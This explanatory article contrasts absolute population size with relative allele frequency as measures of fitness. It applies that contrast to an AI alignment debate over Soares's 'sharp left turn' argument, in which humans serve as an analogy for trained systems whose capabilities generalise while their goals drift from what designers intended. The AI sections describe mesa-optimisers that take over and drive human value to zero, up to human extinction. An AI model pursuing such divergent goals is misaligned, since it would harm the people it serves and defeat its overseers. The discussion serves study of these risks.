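# Absolute population size versus relative allele frequency as measures of fitness

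## Fitness, allele frequency and the argument about eight billion people

Biologists use fitness to describe what natural selection tends to favour. In its simplest form, fitness is the number of surviving offspring that members of a type of plant or animal leave. Population geneticists, who study how the genetic make-up of populations changes over time, mostly compare what share of the next generation will descend from each type instead. The two measures can disagree because a type's share can rise while its numbers fall, or the reverse.

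In the 2020s, this distinction became contentious in a debate about artificial intelligence. Some writers on AI cite humans as a species that evolution shaped for reproduction and that now pursues other things. Others reply that a population of eight billion does not look like a failure to reproduce. The strength of that reply depends on whether fitness is measured by absolute population size or relative allele frequency.

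### Shares and numbers

A *locus* is a place in the genome, and an *allele* is one of the alternative versions of the DNA at that place. Humans carry two copies of most loci, one from each parent. An individual's *genotype* is the alleles it carries at the loci under discussion. A hundred people have 200 copies of such a locus, and if 30 of them are allele A, then the *allele frequency* of A, written p, is 0.15. The frequencies at a locus always sum to 1, so one allele's frequency can rise only if another's falls. Geneticists call an allele *fixed* when it makes up every copy in the population (p = 1). Its frequency cannot rise further, however large the population becomes. Population size is written N.

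*Absolute fitness*, W, is the expected number of surviving offspring of an individual with a given genotype. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) takes this expectation over one complete life cycle, so it covers both the chance of surviving to breed and the number of offspring. A genotype with W = 1 just replaces itself. *Relative fitness*, w, is W divided by a common standard, here the population mean, W̄.

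A few lines of algebra connect W to p. Take organisms that reproduce without sex, so that offspring carry their parent's allele. Suppose that a fraction p of N individuals carry allele A and the rest carry allele a. The pN carriers of A leave pN × W_A offspring. The population as a whole leaves N × W̄, where W̄ = pW_A + (1 − p)W_a. The new frequency, p′, is the first number divided by the second:

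p′ = (pN × W_A) / (N × W̄) = p × W_A / W̄

An allele rises in frequency if its carriers do better than the mean and falls if they do worse. In a sexual species, W_A is the average W of the individuals carrying A, each counted once per copy of A. The rule still holds if each of a parent's two copies of the gene is equally likely to reach a child.

N dropped out of the equation in the last step, and so does any factor that multiplies every genotype's W by the same amount. If a run of good harvests doubles everyone's number of surviving children, the numerator becomes 2pW_A, the denominator becomes 2W̄, and p′ is unchanged. A famine that halves everyone's number of surviving children also leaves p′ unchanged.

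Baake and Wakolbinger (2015), in *Feller's Contributions to Mathematical Biology*, follow this cancellation through a 1967 paper by the mathematician William Feller. In Feller's model each A-type individual leaves μ offspring on average and each a-type leaves μ(1 − k), where k is a number between 0 and 1. After n generations the frequency of a, written qₙ, is

qₙ = q₀(1 − k)ⁿ / (p₀ + q₀(1 − k)ⁿ)

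and μ appears nowhere in it. With μ = 2 the A-types double every generation, and with μ = 0.5 the whole population dies away, yet the share of a follows the same curve in both cases. The formula survives even when crowding cuts the number of offspring as the population fills its habitat, so long as crowding hits both types alike. (Where crowding hurts one genotype more than another, the effect no longer cancels, and a change in numbers does leave a mark on the shares.)

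Baake and Wakolbinger give a practical reason for using relative frequencies instead of absolute numbers, which is that frequencies are easier to measure. Smith and colleagues add a theoretical reason. If a genotype has a constant W above 1, its numbers grow exponentially without limit, which no real population does. A model that tracks only proportions avoids this problem.

Models of this kind are convenient but limited. As Smith and colleagues point out, the modeller sets the population size from outside, so the population never shrinks no matter how badly its members reproduce. Researchers also cannot compare relative fitness across populations. An allele with w = 1.02 among humans and one with w = 1.02 among chimpanzees are gaining share at the same rate within their own species, but these figures do not show which species is more numerous.

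Feller himself was interested in a mistake that came from forgetting this. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had estimated the total loss involved in replacing one allele with a fitter one by adding up the proportion of the population lost to selection in each generation. His typical total was about 30 times the population's size. Feller worked the same case in absolute numbers, with the A-types exactly replacing themselves and the a-types dwindling to nothing. The total lost is then only the number of a-types present at the start, whereas Haldane's sum can exceed the number of a-types that ever lived. Haldane's method is sound only if something holds the population at a constant size, an assumption he had not spelled out.

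Microbiologists can track both population size and relative frequency in a flask, and they use the two measures to answer different questions. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, use absolute fitness for questions about a genotype's abundance, such as whether it will go extinct, and relative fitness for questions such as whether a new mutation will take over.

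### Two families

In a hypothetical community of 10,000 people, 1,000 belong to one lineage and marry among themselves. Because each child has two parents, a couple must raise two surviving children to replace themselves, and W is half the number of surviving children per couple.

| | Growing community | Shrinking community |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving children per couple, lineage | 3 | 1.8 |
| Surviving children per couple, community mean | 4 | 1.5 |
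| Lineage after one generation (from 1,000) | 1,500 | 900 |
| Community after one generation (from 10,000) | 20,000 | 7,500 |
| Lineage's share (from 10%) | 7.5% | 12% |

In the growing community the lineage becomes 1.5 times as large, but its share of the population falls to 3/4 = 0.75 of what it was. If an allele causes the lineage's members to have smaller families than their neighbours, selection is removing that allele from the population. In the shrinking community the lineage falls to 0.9 of its former size, but its share rises by a factor of 1.8/1.5 = 1.2. An allele that caused them to have larger families than their neighbours would be increasing in frequency.

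Both trends become more pronounced if the family sizes of the lineage and its neighbours stay constant for ten generations. The first lineage then has about 58,000 members, less than half of one per cent of a community of 12 million. The second has about 350 members, or 46 per cent of a community of roughly 750. If the second case continues, the lineage's share approaches 100 per cent as its numbers approach zero.

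A lineage with smaller families than average makes up a shrinking share of the population, whatever the cause. This is natural selection on the lineage's alleles only to the extent that those alleles cause the smaller families. If the cause is a religious rule or a bad local water supply, an allele that is common in the lineage will still become less frequent in the population, but the allele itself has no reproductive disadvantage.

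### The selection coefficient

Geneticists usually express the difference in fitness between two genotypes as a proportion, the *selection coefficient* s, where W_A = (1 + s)W_a. This compares A with the other genotype rather than with the population mean, which includes A's own carriers. In the growing community, the lineage's neighbours average about 4.1 children, so the lineage has s = −0.27. In the shrinking community, its neighbours average about 1.5, so s = +0.23.

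With s constant, the odds of A, p/(1 − p), grow by a factor of 1 + s each generation. Fink and Manhart recommend measuring relative fitness as the change in the logarithm of these odds, because a steady advantage then usually appears as a straight line. The value of s does not show whether a population is growing or shrinking. A mutant that multiplies tenfold while the original strain multiplies fivefold has the same s as a mutant that halves while the original strain falls to a quarter.

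A small advantage spreads an allele slowly. At s = 0.01, an allele takes about 440 generations to go from 10 to 90 per cent, or around 11,000 years in humans. Most new alleles with that advantage are lost by chance while carriers are few. Haldane calculated that in a population of constant size, a new mutation with a small advantage s escapes early loss with a probability of about 2s, so about forty-nine out of fifty are lost when s = 0.01. This random change is called *genetic drift*, and it is one reason that the success or failure of a single family is poor evidence about its genes.

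### Inclusive fitness

An individual's alleles can spread through its relatives as well as its own offspring, because relatives carry copies of the same alleles. A worker honey bee has no young, but she feeds her mother's larvae, and an allele for this behavior can spread through the larvae that carry it. W. D. Hamilton introduced *inclusive fitness* in 1964 to handle such cases. It is an individual's effect on its own reproduction plus its effects on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by relatedness.

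Rubin (2024), in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection*, illustrates the two steps of calculating inclusive fitness with a pair of neighbours. One expects three offspring, including one due to the other's help, and helps the other have one extra. The first step subtracts the offspring due to the neighbour's help, leaving two. The second adds the neighbour's extra offspring, multiplied by the pair's relatedness, r. The result is 2 + r, or 2.5 for full siblings (r = ½). Without the first step, an offspring due to help would be counted for both the helper and the parent.

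Relatedness in this sense is measured relative to the rest of the population. Two people who share no more alleles than a random pair have r = 0, even though most of their DNA is identical. Somebody who invents a medicine that saves a billion strangers of average relatedness therefore adds a great deal to N but nothing to the inventor's own inclusive fitness, because the benefit cancels out, as it did with the good harvests.

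### The dispute about AI

The argument about eight billion people goes back to *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting it so that its behaviour scores better on some measure, and the system is *aligned* if it ends up pursuing what they intended. Soares predicted that at some point a system would begin to work well in fields far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He called this the "sharp left turn". He expected the system's abilities to carry over to those fields and its alignment to break down.

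Soares's central analogy was human evolution, with natural selection as the training and "inclusive genetic fitness" as the score. Apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They could not reason about how either would affect the number of their descendants. Humans can, but they kept the old motives and, in Soares's words, "invent condoms". The same brains put people on the moon without generations of selection among rocket engineers. Soares explained the asymmetry by arguing that systems learn the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully in many different training environments, while nothing comparable pulls their goals towards those their designers have in mind.

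This is a claim about what human minds aim at. In a second essay of the same year, *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares divided it into two parts, neither of which is about how many people exist. The first, which he considered hardly controversial, is that people do not literally optimise for genetic fitness and regularly trade it away for other things. The second, which he considered more contentious, is that an AI that valued goodness only in the way people value their genetic fitness would produce a future that was not particularly good.

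The phrase "inclusive genetic fitness", which is not a standard term in biology, has caused some of the confusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of Soares's institute, had used it in an earlier essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, about imaginary agents who care about nothing else, and AI writers commonly shorten it to IGF. One reader complained in the comments on a 2023 dialogue about the dispute that the phrase conflates an individual's inclusive fitness with an allele's frequency. People in the AI debate have used IGF to mean a person's own and relatives' offspring, an allele's share of the gene pool, and the total number of gene copies in a species. The medicine example shows how much the first and last of these can differ.

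Soares's critics relied on total population. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell argued at length that humans are an alignment success by any reasonable score, since they outnumber a typical species of great ape by more than ten thousand to one. A pseudonymous writer, TekhneMakre, objected that selection promotes alleles that increase their relative frequency, and that people plainly pass up chances to do that for their own alleles. They continued the debate that October in the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*. Cannell's evidence was a very large population size, N, which doesn't show the change in allele frequency, p, that TekhneMakre used as the standard. Growth that multiplies the count of every allele equally cancels out of p, so the population could have reached eight billion whether the frequency of any given allele rose, fell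 or stayed the same.

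## The case for judging by the size of the species

Cannell expected people to dispute his measure of fitness and dismissed the dispute in advance. His essay, *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, starts from an engineering worry about powerful processes that search for designs scoring well on some measure. Such a process might produce a planner with aims of its own, which AI researchers call a *mesa-optimiser*, and the planner might then take over and drive the original score to zero. In the AI case, the score is whatever humans value, and zero is human extinction. Cannell asked whether anything like that happened when natural selection produced human brains.

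### The score and the missing ruins

Cannell scored evolution by the number of copies of "the human defining genes", which in practice is headcount. Suppose that L loci carry an allele that every human has and no other ape has. At two copies per locus, N people hold about 2NL copies of these alleles. L stays the same as the population grows, so the score is proportional to N. Cannell's ratio of more than ten thousand to one between humans and a typical great ape species is right, since no other living great ape species has as many as 800,000 members.

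Cannell also argued that if intelligence tended to turn animals away from reproducing, some species would have acquired language and technology and then died out "simply due to becoming too intelligent to reproduce". Archaeologists would then find the ruins of cities built by intelligent dinosaurs or early elephants. They have found no such ruins, and Cannell concluded that these failures are uncommon. He conceded that humans could not have observed the failure of their own line, but the ruins of other species would still be there to find.

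The missing ruins are weaker evidence than they seem. A reply under the essay offered three possible explanations for them: such failures are rare, intelligent species are so rare that few have had the chance to fail, or intelligent species usually leave biology behind, so there is only ever one such transition to observe. We cannot tell which explanations are correct, because the record contains no other technological civilisation, thriving or ruined. The closest cases we have are the extinct *hominins*, the species more closely related to humans than to chimpanzees. Researchers do not generally attribute their extinction to a loss of interest in children. According to van Holstein and Foley (2024), in *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins*, the search for causes has concentrated on climate, and their own study looked at competition between species.

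Soares had cited condom use as evidence that people do not aim at genetic fitness. Cannell called this the "naive engineer fallacy", meaning the mistake of faulting one component of a design that works extremely well overall. He thought a brain that chose meals and partners by calculating their effect on its fitness would probably have been a bad design. Selection instead produced many overlapping mechanisms, so that reproduction continues when some fail. He added that some people do pursue descendants deliberately, citing the old nobility's talk of bloodlines. If the other mechanisms began to fail too often, the genes behind this deliberate pursuit would become more common.

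That backup is plausible, but it works through relative allele frequency and would operate whether or not the population was growing.

In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell put the argument more formally. E stands for how well the world scores by evolution's measure, and B for how well it satisfies what human brains pursue. For the past 10,000 years or so, people have mostly changed the world in ways that raise B, and E has risen enormously too. Cannell inferred that the mismatch between B and E, whatever its details, has reduced E very little on balance. If E is headcount, this is hard to dispute as a claim about the past, but it is weaker evidence about motives. TekhneMakre answered that technology gives people power, and a species with more power becomes more numerous for a time, whatever it wants. People who wanted comfort and people who wanted descendants might both have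 taken up farming, so the growth that followed does not show which motive people had.

### Individual failures and large numbers

TekhneMakre objected that people pass up chances to spread their own alleles. Cannell replied that individual failure is normal. Selection depends on differences in reproduction, and in many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce. He estimated the human share at over half of women and perhaps under half of men.

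TekhneMakre asked whether the individual could have reproduced by trying. A healthy adult who decides against children could have, so that decision is evidence about what people want, whereas the death of a child from measles is not. Cannell thought the difference didn't matter to evolution, since dying young and choosing not to breed are just failures of different organs. This is correct as a description of selection, because an allele that lowers fertility through a motive disappears as surely as one that lowers it equally through a weak heart. But Cannell did not address motives, which were the subject of Soares's original claim.

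Cannell also argued that large populations average out individual deviation. A population can be "perfectly aligned", he wrote, even when nearly every member is close to completely misaligned. A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that people's efforts tend towards having descendants by an average of 0.05 on some scale, and that independent individual quirks add variation with a standard deviation of 1. The tendency is too small to detect in any one person. Averaging over 10,000 people reduces the variation by a factor of √10,000 = 100, to 0.01, so the common tendency is five times as large as the noise.

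However, averaging removes only the deviations that differ from person to person. If everyone shares a taste for sex without pregnancy, the average person has it too, and adding more people doesn't reduce it. Soares's examples, hunger and sexual pleasure, are motives that nearly everyone shares.

### Dominance and body mass

Other people in the debate argue from ecology instead of population size. One comment on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* read, "This is the Anthropocene — case closed." Humans dominate nearly every ecosystem on land, have fished some marine populations to collapse and are causing a mass extinction. Proponents of this view argue that if humans were much more successful, they would wreck the ecosystems that keep them alive.

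Another commenter proposed the total body mass of the population, which has the advantage that small animals no longer win just by being small. By that measure cattle beat humans. The commenter set this result aside on the grounds that people deliberately breed cattle for food. It is a reasonable thing to say, but it changes the measure. If abundance counts only when a species' own abilities produced it, then somebody has to show what produced it, and neither a headcount nor a weighing can do that. (Chickens outnumber people by about three to one for the same reason.)

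Cannell's claim that the choice of metric makes no difference is fair for measures of bulk, because humans rank at or near the top on headcount among apes, on body mass and on ecological impact. The claim does not extend to allele frequency, which gives a whole species no score because the frequencies at a locus always sum to 1.

### General evolution and the evolution of one lineage

So far the argument has assumed that the species is what should be scored. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* TekhneMakre traced the disagreement to two meanings of the word "evolution". *General evolution* is the process by which patterns that make themselves more common come to dominate, whether they are genes, organisms or catchy ideas. If this process has a goal, it is roughly that there should be things that make many copies of themselves. *Lineage evolution* is the history of a single branch of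 the tree of life. The human lineage runs from the first living thing through each ancestral species to *Homo sapiens*. According to TekhneMakre, selection at every step promoted genes that made organisms good at increasing those genes' share of the next generation.

A human population of eight billion looks like a success for general evolution. TekhneMakre replied that general evolution did very little to design people. Nearly all of that design took place inside the human lineage, where selection had a different criterion.

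One commenter on Cannell's essay accused him of choosing the goal after seeing the result. The commenter argued that anyone can run a long search, pick its most extreme outcome and declare that outcome the goal, so no search would ever count as a failure. Another commenter thought this unfair because Cannell had not invented selection among species to suit humans. Some species have always multiplied more than others and left more descendant species, as the ancestor of all mammals did.

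General evolution is nevertheless a poor standard for success, because whatever becomes common satisfies it. If software minds replaced people and copied themselves by the trillion, general evolution would be more successful than ever even as human alleles vanished. Cannell wrote in the comments that other information is increasingly replacing genes as the kind of pattern that matters. His original score was narrower, since it counted human genes and treated human extinction as failure. To defend that score as the aim of evolution, he needs a process that selects some species over others, and biologists have studied one.

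### How biologists score a species

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) wrote that a population evolves by natural selection if its members differ, if the differences affect survival and reproduction, and if offspring tend to inherit their parents' fitness. Genes, organisms, populations and species can all meet these conditions. *Species selection* occurs when species differ in how often they go extinct or split into new species, and those differences depend on the species' traits. In an early account, *A theory of evolution above the species level*, the palaeontologist Steven Stanley (1975) argued that species selection favours species that last a long time or split often, and so leave many daughter species.

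In this process a split counts as a birth and an extinction as a death, and the number of individuals counts as neither. Lewontin made the same point about populations. A population survives if it has not died out, "regardless of the numbers of individuals it contains", and it reproduces by founding new colonies that share its characteristic property. Suppose that a species splits at rate b per million years and goes extinct at rate d, and that its descendants have the same rates. The expected number of descendant species after t million years is

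e^((b − d)t)

With b = 0.4 and d = 0.3, one species leaves an average of e, or about 2.7, species after ten million years. The formula doesn't include N, so N matters only if it changes b or d.

In *The Units and Levels of Selection*, the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha describes zebras whose average running speed rises over time because faster zebras escape predators, leave more offspring and pass on their speed. Running speed is the trait, and the number of offspring is the fitness. Palaeontologists likewise treat the population size of a species, N, as a trait, like its geographic range, that may help the species to last or to split into new ones.

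A large population probably does help a species to last. *Alternative models of speciation in the context of phylogeny*, from the Digital Atlas of Ancient Life, gives the usual rule that a species with more individuals is less likely to go extinct, except when it grows so much that it exhausts its resources. But the benefit shrinks quickly as the population grows. For asexual organisms with W = 1.01, Haldane's approximation gives a probability of about 0.98 that any one individual's line of descent dies out by chance. With 100 founders, the probability that all of their lines die out is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13 per cent. With 1,000 founders, it is about two in a billion. A species of a million is therefore already safe from this kind of bad luck. Something that strikes every individual at once, such as an asteroid, could still destroy it, and a few billion more individuals would be much less protection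 against that.

The success of organisms also does not seem to add up to the success of species. If it did, the fitness of organisms and the fitness of species would vary together, and *The case for species selection* reports no evidence that they do.

The human record looks much weaker on this measure. Puschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, sorted hominin fossils from the past seven million years into 21 groups, most of which specialists regard as separate species. Only one group survives. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and has no daughter species, whereas orangutans, whose total population is no larger than a small city's, make up three species. A proper score would use rates of speciation and extinction, which van Holstein and Foley have estimated for hominins from the fossil record. Their results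 suggest that the number of hominin species had an upper limit, and that new species appeared less often as the group approached it.

This doesn't make humans a failure, because a species only 300,000 years old has had little time to split, and its worldwide range ought to protect it from extinction. But nothing in the species-level record corresponds to Cannell's factor of ten thousand. His extinction test fares better, because species selection depends on extinction as well as speciation. Humans have passed that test so far, but so have gorillas, whose population is more than ten thousand times smaller.

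### Which level built the human mind

TekhneMakre claimed that species selection contributed little to the design of humans compared with selection within each ancestral species. This claim is compatible with species selection happening.

Lewontin explained that the speed of selection depends on how much the competing units differ in fitness, how reliably they pass on their differences and how quickly they are born and die. Species do worst on turnover, which the entry *Selection* (2001) in the Encyclopedia of Life Sciences rates as high for individuals and very low for species. Over seven million years, hominins went through about 280,000 generations of 25 years, each with thousands of births and deaths, but only a couple of dozen species are known. Even if all 21 groups in the study by Puschel and colleagues had been rivals and species selection had picked the winner, choosing one out of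 21 would settle fewer than five yes-or-no questions about how to build a brain. Gould and Lloyd (1999) argue that species are units of selection but accept that they may not evolve many adaptations of their own.

Stanley, by contrast, argued that selection within established species works too slowly to explain the major features of evolution. He thought that most change happens more or less at random when species split, and that species selection then determines the direction of the long-term trend. Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge applied a similar idea to human ancestors. They held that brain size stayed roughly constant within each hominin species and that the average rose because the larger-brained species did better. If they were right, species selection would explain much of human intelligence, and Cannell's choice of unit would look much stronger.

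Fossil skulls provide a test. Du and colleagues (2018), in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, divided the long rise in hominin brain volume between change inside lineages and the appearance and disappearance of species. Change inside lineages produced 64 per cent of the rise when they sorted the fossils into many species, and 88 per cent when they sorted them into fewer. (The classification matters because drawing a species boundary across a slowly changing lineage turns some of the change within a species into a difference between two.)

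Puschel and colleagues used 285 measurements of skull capacity, with estimates of body mass and date. They ran each model 1,000 times to allow for uncertainty about ages, classification and the shape of the family tree. Within species, brain size relative to body size rose over time, and more steeply in later species. Differences in brain size between species corresponded to differences in body mass and showed no separate trend over time.

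*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023) takes the opposing view. Average brain volume grew about fourfold, from roughly 350 to 1,499 millilitres, but with many periods of stasis rather than the smooth increase one would expect from pressures within species. This counts against a single steady pressure, but counts less against selection within species, which can stop and start. Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, review the evidence and favour change within lineages, but they do not think the two levels are mutually exclusive. A pressure for larger brains would enlarge the brains of each lineage exposed to it and help the lineages that responded best to outlast the others.

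The evidence on brain size therefore mostly supports TekhneMakre. It is only indirect evidence about minds, since a skull does not show whether an individual wanted children. It also leaves open what kind of selection acted within each lineage, which could include competition between families, bands and regional populations as well as between individuals.

TekhneMakre imagined an allele that slightly helps its carriers while slightly reducing how much everyone in the species reproduces. It would spread until every member carried it, even if the species then died out. Cannell replied that such an allele can spread so successfully that it fails in the long run, and that selection on larger units then favours defences against it. He described a species as groups within groups, with competition at every scale, and pointed out that genomes do contain defences against retroviruses and *transposons*,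 stretches of DNA that copy themselves to new places in the genome.

Lewontin described two cases in which selection between groups is strong. In house mice, a male with one copy of an allele called t passes it to about 85 per cent of his working sperm, while a male with two copies is sterile. One or two males usually dominate a small group of mice. Sometimes all of a group's males are sterile, and the group dies out, along with its t alleles. The second case is the myxoma virus, which killed more than 99 per cent of infected rabbits when Australians first released it, and later became milder. The viruses in each rabbit are in effect a separate population. Mosquitoes carry the virus between rabbits but do not bite dead ones, so strains that killed quickly had less chance to spread.

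These cases support Cannell's claim that selection on groups can restrain alleles that harm them. But mouse groups and infected rabbits are small and short-lived, and Lewontin expected selection between populations to be effective mainly where populations form and die out almost as fast as individuals are born and die. Human bands might sometimes have met that condition, but the human species as a whole does not.

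A more basic difficulty is that multilevel selection still measures relative success, not total numbers. David Sloan Wilson, a biologist and leading defender of multilevel selection, begins his list of principles in *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection* (2017) with the principle that natural selection is based on relative fitness, judged against other organisms in the vicinity. Lewontin likewise described selection between populations as a process by which one population increases its proportion of the species. A tribe that drives out its neighbours succeeds on this measure even if the war leaves fewer people alive in total.

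Cannell's final argument was that the level at which competition happens does not matter. He wrote that corporations largely optimise for profit, even though most innovation in large ones comes from competition inside the firm. But managers choose between competing projects partly by how much money they expect each to make, and a firm whose departments ruin one another goes bankrupt. A species has no managers, so if an allele increases its share while reducing population size, nothing outside the population corrects the problem until whole groups or species begin to die out, which for species happens slowly and rarely.

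The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes between the entity that benefits from selection and the entity that shows the adaptations selection has built. The human species has benefited from human intelligence, at least in numbers, but it does not follow that competition between species produced that intelligence.

### Headcount as a share

Cannell's score is closer to his critics' measure than the argument between them suggests, because dividing the number of people by that of a typical ape species makes it relative. Let P be the human share of all living great apes, people included. If the human population grows by a factor G over some period, and the total number of great apes grows by a factor Ḡ, then

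P′ = P × G / Ḡ

This is the equation for allele frequency with species in place of alleles. P is now well above 99.9 per cent and, like the frequency of an allele close to fixation, can barely rise further. Cannell's ratio of people to other apes, like the odds of an allele, has no upper limit.

A ratio depends on the competitors' numbers as much as on the winner's. Cannell's ratio of humans to other apes would double if loggers and hunters halved the number of other apes, even if the human population stayed the same. The ratio also depends on which competitors are chosen. The ratio of humans to chickens, for example, would be only about a third.

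An allele can do well compared with the genes of other species while losing ground within its own. Suppose that there were five million people when farming began, a common estimate, and that an allele made up 10 per cent of the ten million copies of its locus. If it has since fallen to 5 per cent among eight billion people, its copies have increased from one million to 800 million. Compared with the genes of other apes, it has done extraordinarily well because the human population has grown, but among humans it has lost half its share to an alternative allele.

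## The case for judging by relative allele frequency

An allele that went from one million copies to 800 million while losing half its share looks successful only as long as the population keeps growing. If the population levels off at ten billion and the share halves again, to 2.5 per cent, the number of copies falls to 500 million. If the halving continues, the allele disappears even though the population hasn't shrunk. People who judge selection by relative frequency would say that the allele had been unsuccessful from the start.

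### Rivals for the same locus

The biologists George Williams and Richard Dawkins gave this view its best-known form. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), Williams argued that a whole genotype is too short-lived for selection to build on, because sexual reproduction breaks it up after one generation, whereas a short stretch of DNA can pass unchanged through thousands of bodies. Dawkins added in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that an allele competes with the other alleles that could occupy the same place on the chromosome. A lion's allele for keen eyesight competes with lion alleles for poorer eyesight, and a rise in the number of lions helps them all.

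Shares also matter to how selection builds anything complicated. Suppose that a new allele is useful only to individuals that also carry five particular alleles at other loci. If 10 per cent of individuals carry each of the five, and they occur independently, only one individual in 100,000 has the full set. If 99 per cent carry each, about 95 in 100 do. Doubling the population changes neither proportion. An organ with many parts therefore depends on alleles becoming nearly universal, one after another, and a large N is no substitute. (A large population does produce more new mutations for selection to work on, so N is not irrelevant.)

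TekhneMakre did not accept population size as the standard because Soares's analogy concerns the process that designed human brains, and within the human lineage that process kept whichever alleles became more common relative to their alternatives.

### Gene A and gene B

In the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, TekhneMakre described two genes. Gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, but every copy of it makes everyone, carrier or not, reproduce slightly less. Gene B makes its carriers reproduce slightly less than others, but every copy makes everyone reproduce slightly more. TekhneMakre said that A spreads to every member of the species, even if this drives the species extinct, and that B disappears.

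Some illustrative numbers show how this happens. Take an asexual species in which A has frequency p, and let individuals without A have

W_a = 1.10 − 0.30p

Carriers of A have 1.05 times as many surviving offspring as non-carriers, whatever p is. The odds of A therefore grow by 5 per cent every generation, and A takes about 188 generations to go from 1 to 99 per cent. A population that starts with a million individuals changes as follows.

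| Generation | Frequency of A | Mean W | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.10 | 1 million |
| 50 | 10% | 1.07 | 75 million |
| 86 | 40% | 1.00 | 350 million |
| 130 | 85% | 0.88 | 18 million |
| 188 | 99% | 0.84 | 2,000 |

The population grows until A reaches about 40 per cent, then collapses. In generation 100, an individual with A leaves about 0.98 offspring and an individual without it about 0.93. Both types are declining in number, but A's frequency is still rising. Once A is fixed, mean W stays at 0.84, and the remaining population of 2,000 dies out in about 45 generations.

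A spreads because only its carriers benefit from it, while the harm falls on everyone. In a population of a million, one extra carrier raises p by a millionth, which lowers each individual's W by 0.0000003. The carrier gains about 0.05 offspring. The total harm to the population is 0.3 offspring, more than five times the carrier's gain, but it falls equally on individuals with and without A. It therefore cancels out of the equation for allele frequency, as would a famine that halved everyone's offspring.

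The allele that A replaces is a gene B, so the same table covers that case too. Carriers of B leave about 5 per cent fewer offspring than carriers of A, but everyone does better when B is more common. Its frequency falls from 99 per cent to 1 per cent as the population heads for extinction. A mutation that recreated B in the dying population would not save it, because the first carrier would again leave fewer offspring than its neighbours.

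TekhneMakre added that the argument depends on a niche of fixed capacity, meaning a habitat that can support only so many individuals, but not on sexual reproduction. While a species still has room to grow, selection comes closer to favouring a higher count of genes. TekhneMakre thought that this phase is short because the species soon fills the space, after which one allele can increase in number only if another decreases.

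This concession is broader than it needs to be, because A gains 5 per cent on its rival in every generation of the table, during growth as well as decline. Room to grow lets an allele lose share without losing copies. Over the first 50 generations, individuals without A fall from 99 to 90 per cent of the population while their numbers rise from about one million to 67 million. In a full habitat, where mean W is 1, any allele that loses share also loses copies.

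People have been enlarging their own niche since they began to farm, as Cannell could reply, but growth from five million people to eight billion over 400 generations averages less than 2 per cent a generation. An allele that lost 2 per cent of its share each generation would have kept roughly the same numbers throughout, and one that lost share faster would have become rarer in absolute terms too.

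### Could people have done better?

In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre applied the argument to people by asking whether a person who had simply been trying to reproduce would obviously have reproduced more. TekhneMakre thought the answer was plainly yes for many people. Very many people have sex while taking care to avoid pregnancy, although they could raise the children, and few men take much interest in donating sperm.

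Cannell correctly replies that most individuals of many species fail to reproduce, but the test is how hard they try. Most male elephant seals never mate, for example, but those that reach adulthood fight for the chance, and the losers could not have done much better by trying harder. A couple who stop at two children, by contrast, could often have raised a third.

Cannell argued against a brain that calculates fitness partly on the grounds that a human brain has only about 20 watts of power. He also noted that nobody could have aimed at inclusive fitness by name before 1964, though a Sumerian could have lived for the success of his children and kin. These are good reasons not to expect people to think like geneticists, but they do little to explain how men treat sperm donation, which requires no difficult calculation. A man needs to know only that it produces children whom other people will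 raise. One commenter on Cannell's essay suggested that men who really wanted genetic success would pay their life savings to donate, whereas sperm banks usually have to pay donors.

*Some humans are fitness maximizers* says that a man with that goal would probably meet or fake all the criteria for sperm donation and donate as often as possible, perhaps using a dozen false identities.

A Dutch donor known in the press as Simon came close to this. Gore-Langton's *We have to stop this man* (2026) reported that he was 43, had donated to several sperm banks and mainly approached women online. He used several aliases, according to OOG Groningen's *Aantal kinderen massadonor Simon blijkt hoger* (2026). A hospital in Groningen turned him away in 2021, after he had fathered seven children with five women through its sperm bank, but GIC's *Massadonor Simon was bekend bij UMCG* reports that he continued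 through other banks and privately. Journalists had counted 121 children by August 2026. In a letter to parents, summarised in Hart van Nederland's *Massadonor biecht op in brief* (2026), he gave the total as at least 199. He said 172 were born in the Netherlands, 15 in Germany, 11 in Belgium and one elsewhere in Europe.

Simon has two gene copies at most loci and passes one to each child. His 199 children carry 199 of these copies, so his W is 99.5, compared with 1 for a father of two. If the next generation is as large as this one, Simon's share of the world's gene copies rises roughly a hundredfold, from one in eight billion to about one in 80 million, which barely changes the species' gene pool.

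How much Simon's children would affect an allele depends on how common it already is. If Simon carried the only copy of an allele, about 100 of his children would inherit it, raising the number of copies from one to about 100. If the allele already made up 15 per cent of the world's copies of the gene, his children would make no measurable difference to that share.

A donor with many children may not have been trying to have them. EBU's *Donor 7069* (2025), a joint investigation by European broadcasters, traced at least 197 children to a Dane who had started donating as a student in 2005. The European Sperm Bank sold his sperm to 67 clinics in 14 countries, and in some of those countries the number of children or families exceeded national limits. He may not have intended to have so many. Up to a fifth of his sperm cells carried a mutation in TP53, a gene that protects against tumours, so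 as many as 40 of the children could have inherited a high risk of cancer. Neither he nor the bank knew about the mutation. It became more common because of how the bank distributed his sperm, but selection will tend to remove it, since some of the children who inherited it have already died.

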